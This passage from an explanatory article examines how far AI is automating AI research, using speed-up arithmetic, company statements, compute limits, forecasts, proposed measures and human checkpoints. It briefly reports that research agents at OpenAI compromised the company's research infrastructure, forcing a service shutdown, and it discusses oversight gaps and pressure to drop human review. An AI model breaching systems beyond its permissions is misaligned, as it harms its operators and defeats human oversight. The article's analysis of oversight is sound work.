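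Research might respond differently. A company can have good reasons not to release software more often, such as to avoid annoying customers with constant updates, whereas a laboratory would usually welcome more findings. Teams may also need time to reorganise around such new tools. Still, the study shows that the amount of code AI writes would be a misleading measure of the pace of research.

### Two statements from Google

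Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

AI was already writing more than 75% of the laboratory's production code by then, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September. However, about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

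Senior people at Google describe the effect more strongly. In a discussion that Google released in the same week as Argon, co-founder Sergey Brin said that AI development inside the company was accelerating and that models had begun helping build their successors, according to ifeng's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which can in turn help build the next version.

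These statements are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose coding took 30% of a research team's time and AI made it twice as fast. The whole process would then be 1.18 times as fast. A manager could reasonably call that a major factor, and a safety team could reasonably say it was not a significant acceleration. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, since Google launched four Gemini 4 models in that period.

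The safety report is the better evidence, because it was an attempt to measure the effect on the whole process. The News International gives no comparable measurement to support Kavukcuoglu's statement. The faster launches are also hard to attribute to AI, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Both sources may also be biased, since a company may prefer a modest figure in a safety report and an impressive one in an interview.

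### Waiting for chips

An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but then has to wait for the experiment to run. Suppose that 20 of the 55 percentage points for implementation in the imaginary project are spent waiting for training runs. If AI speeds up only the other 35 points tenfold, the project becomes 1.46 times as fast instead of 1.98. A laboratory can run more experiments in parallel only if it has enough chips.

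OpenAI says computing power limits research and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

A restriction that OpenAI imposed that month suggests how scarce compute is. After early signs that its new Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, the company allowed work on it only in more secure environments. In the following week, the compute assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If chips had been plentiful, many of the freed ones would probably have stayed idle.

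Scarce compute also changes which ideas are worth having. A laboratory limited to 1,000 runs a month gets 50 successes from ideas with a 5% hit rate and 10 from ideas with a 1% hit rate. Each idea tested uses up a run, so it no longer matters that the weaker ideas cost almost nothing. The cost model favours cheap AI ideas only while tests are also cheap. If chips become the main limit, research judgement becomes more valuable.

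### Slow progress or a sudden jump

According to the essay in AI as Normal Technology that accompanied the shadow evaluations, better AI should bring dramatic gains if the bottlenecks to fully automated research are easy to remove, but if many remain that are hard to remove, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI will make little difference overall.

The essay considers the slower future more likely. It predicts quick progress on tasks with a clear score, such as making AI systems more efficient, but says this probably won't lead to explosive progress in all areas. It also predicts bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet. Energy was an earlier example, since companies had begun investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres before people realised how important it was to build energy infrastructure for them.

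The argument for a jump uses the same arithmetic. In the imaginary project, making implementation and writing a hundred times as fast makes the whole project only 3.88 times as fast. If AI then speeds up ideas and design by the same factor, the whole project becomes a hundred times as fast. Almost all the gain comes from speeding up ideas and design, so research could seem stuck until shortly before it became very fast.

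The jump is much smaller if the last stage is automated gradually. AI might, for instance, learn to choose between two proposed methods long before it can tell which problems matter. If AI first takes over half of the work on ideas and design, the factor rises from 3.88 to about 7.5. Compute would reduce the jump further, since training runs would still take time after AI had taken over everything people do.

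Some bottlenecks seem to be easing. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues with faulty experiments, but attendance dropped in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes an informal test by a researcher who asks each new generation of models to rebuild an old project of about 500 lines of code, which evolves three-dimensional shapes to match a word. The models still failed at installing a tool, debugging their own work and judging the shapes by eye. The researcher expected AI to overcome all of these problems within a year, but did not expect it to come up with a simple, neat idea of that kind in that time.

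Google's finding of no significant acceleration doesn't show which future is more likely, because overall gains would be small in either one as long as people still do one slow stage. Whether AI is getting better at that stage is more useful evidence. AI was still weak there in the shadow evaluations, where agents did the engineering but gave up on good ideas after poor tests.

Research could also speed up a lot without any jump. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that AI companies can make large gains by shortening the time between a researcher's idea and its result. AI would write the code, run the experiments, look for bugs and flag problems, while people kept supplying the ideas. Companies could train models for these tasks by recording what their own researchers type. On this view, tests of whether AI can do research alone are a poor guide to how fast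 a company is moving. The imaginary project supports this up to a limit, since people who keep all the ideas and design can work almost four times as fast, but no faster.

### The March 2028 target

OpenAI has set the most specific public date for an automated researcher, March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, the company originally said only that it was "plausible" it would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by then. In September 2026, after announcing that it had met its earlier target of a research intern, OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward the researcher.

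Meeting the first target is some evidence that OpenAI can forecast its own progress, though OpenAI judged that success itself. The second target requires a different ability, because the researcher would set its own questions instead of doing well-defined tasks for people, as the intern does. "A legitimate AI researcher" is also vague enough that people could disagree in March 2028 about whether it exists.

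Even if OpenAI meets the target, research would not be fully automated. The company says it wants to build a researcher that works under human supervision, and that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement.

Other forecasts are earlier, but they are for the start of recursive self-improvement, which can come when AI first gives useful help, years before it can work without people. Most of the researchers Gladstone AI interviewed for an October 2026 report expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months, according to ifeng. They included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who can see unpublished results but may share their employers' optimism. Google had already begun, by Brin's description.

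A joint statement reproduced by Clark, whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, is more careful about what would follow. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress".

### How to measure automation

Better records inside AI companies would help to test these forecasts. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far automation has gone and what it does to human oversight. Five of them bear directly on the order of automation:

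| Measure | What it records | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | How people divide their hours among research activities | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Capital share | Spending on compute as a share of all research spending | Also rises when chips become more expensive |
| Comparison trials | How people, AI and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Expensive, and the choice of tasks can favour one side |
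| Permission lists | What AI may do, and how much human approval it needs | Shows the rules, not whether people follow them |
| Oversight retrospectives | How often AI's work has defects at each level of human checking | Takes a lot of effort and misses defects nobody finds |

Researcher time is the most useful of these measures for applying Amdahl's law, because it shows which stage now slows the rest. If people spend a growing share of their hours choosing questions and interpreting results, the other stages are probably becoming automated. If they then spend fewer hours on those two tasks and the research stays as good, automation may be starting to remove the last bottleneck.

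OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' output by type of work is a partial substitute. An equivalent breakdown of human hours would be more informative, because an agent's brief decision may replace a week of meetings.

Trials that compare mixed teams of people and AI with AI alone could show when a stage no longer needs people. As long as the mixed teams do better, people still add something. How much they add depends on the setup, since a team in which a person only approves finished work may do no better than AI alone.

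No single measure is enough, because a falling number of researchers, for instance, could reflect either automation or a shrinking budget. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. They would be worried, for example, if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while defects in AI's work became more common. They suggest that companies give governments the more sensitive figures in confidence. OpenAI goes further in one respect and wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

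### Where people would check the work

The order of automation also determines where a human checkpoint fits naturally:

| What AI does | Natural checkpoint | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and design | Before each experiment | Ideas that sound good but don't work |
| Implementation | When people choose the question, and again when they interpret the results | Code that doesn't follow the plan, or harmful actions during a run |
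| All stages, with a score to improve | When people choose the score, and again when they test the winning method on new data | Everything the agents do in between |

Automating ideas first protects best against dangerous experiments, because a person still has to carry them out. That protection is lost if implementation is automated first. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A person who only approved the research questions and read the final results could easily have missed the compromise. If agents run the experiments, a person or another system has to monitor them while they work.

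Checkpoints also limit how fast research can go. Suppose human approval takes up 5% of the original project time and AI makes everything else a hundred times as fast. The whole project then becomes 16.8 times as fast, and no further improvement in AI could make it more than 20 times as fast. Without the checkpoint, it would be about a hundred times as fast. The better AI gets, the more a laboratory gains by dropping the last human check. The joint statement warns that companies and countries already face intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

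A checkpoint is useful only if the person understands what they are approving. Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, so a researcher who approves 200 plans a day without reading them isn't providing any. They use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight research needs and what it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work to check and leaving fewer researchers who know the details. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed records that AI can help search.

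The cost model is a reason to reserve human review for the decisions where it matters most. Reviewing every $100 test made AI's ideas far more expensive than people's, but a $200 review adds only 2% to the cost of a $10,000 test. A laboratory could let agents run cheap, harmless tests freely and require approval for anything expensive, dangerous or hard to undo.

A permission list is a practical way to set this out. In the training-schedule project, an agent might be free to fix crashes and to train small classifiers for up to an hour, but would need a researcher's approval to start the full thirty runs, change how the script calculates test error, or send the paper to a conference. The thirty runs need approval because of their cost. Changing the error calculation takes seconds and costs nothing, but it needs approval because it could make every later result meaningless.
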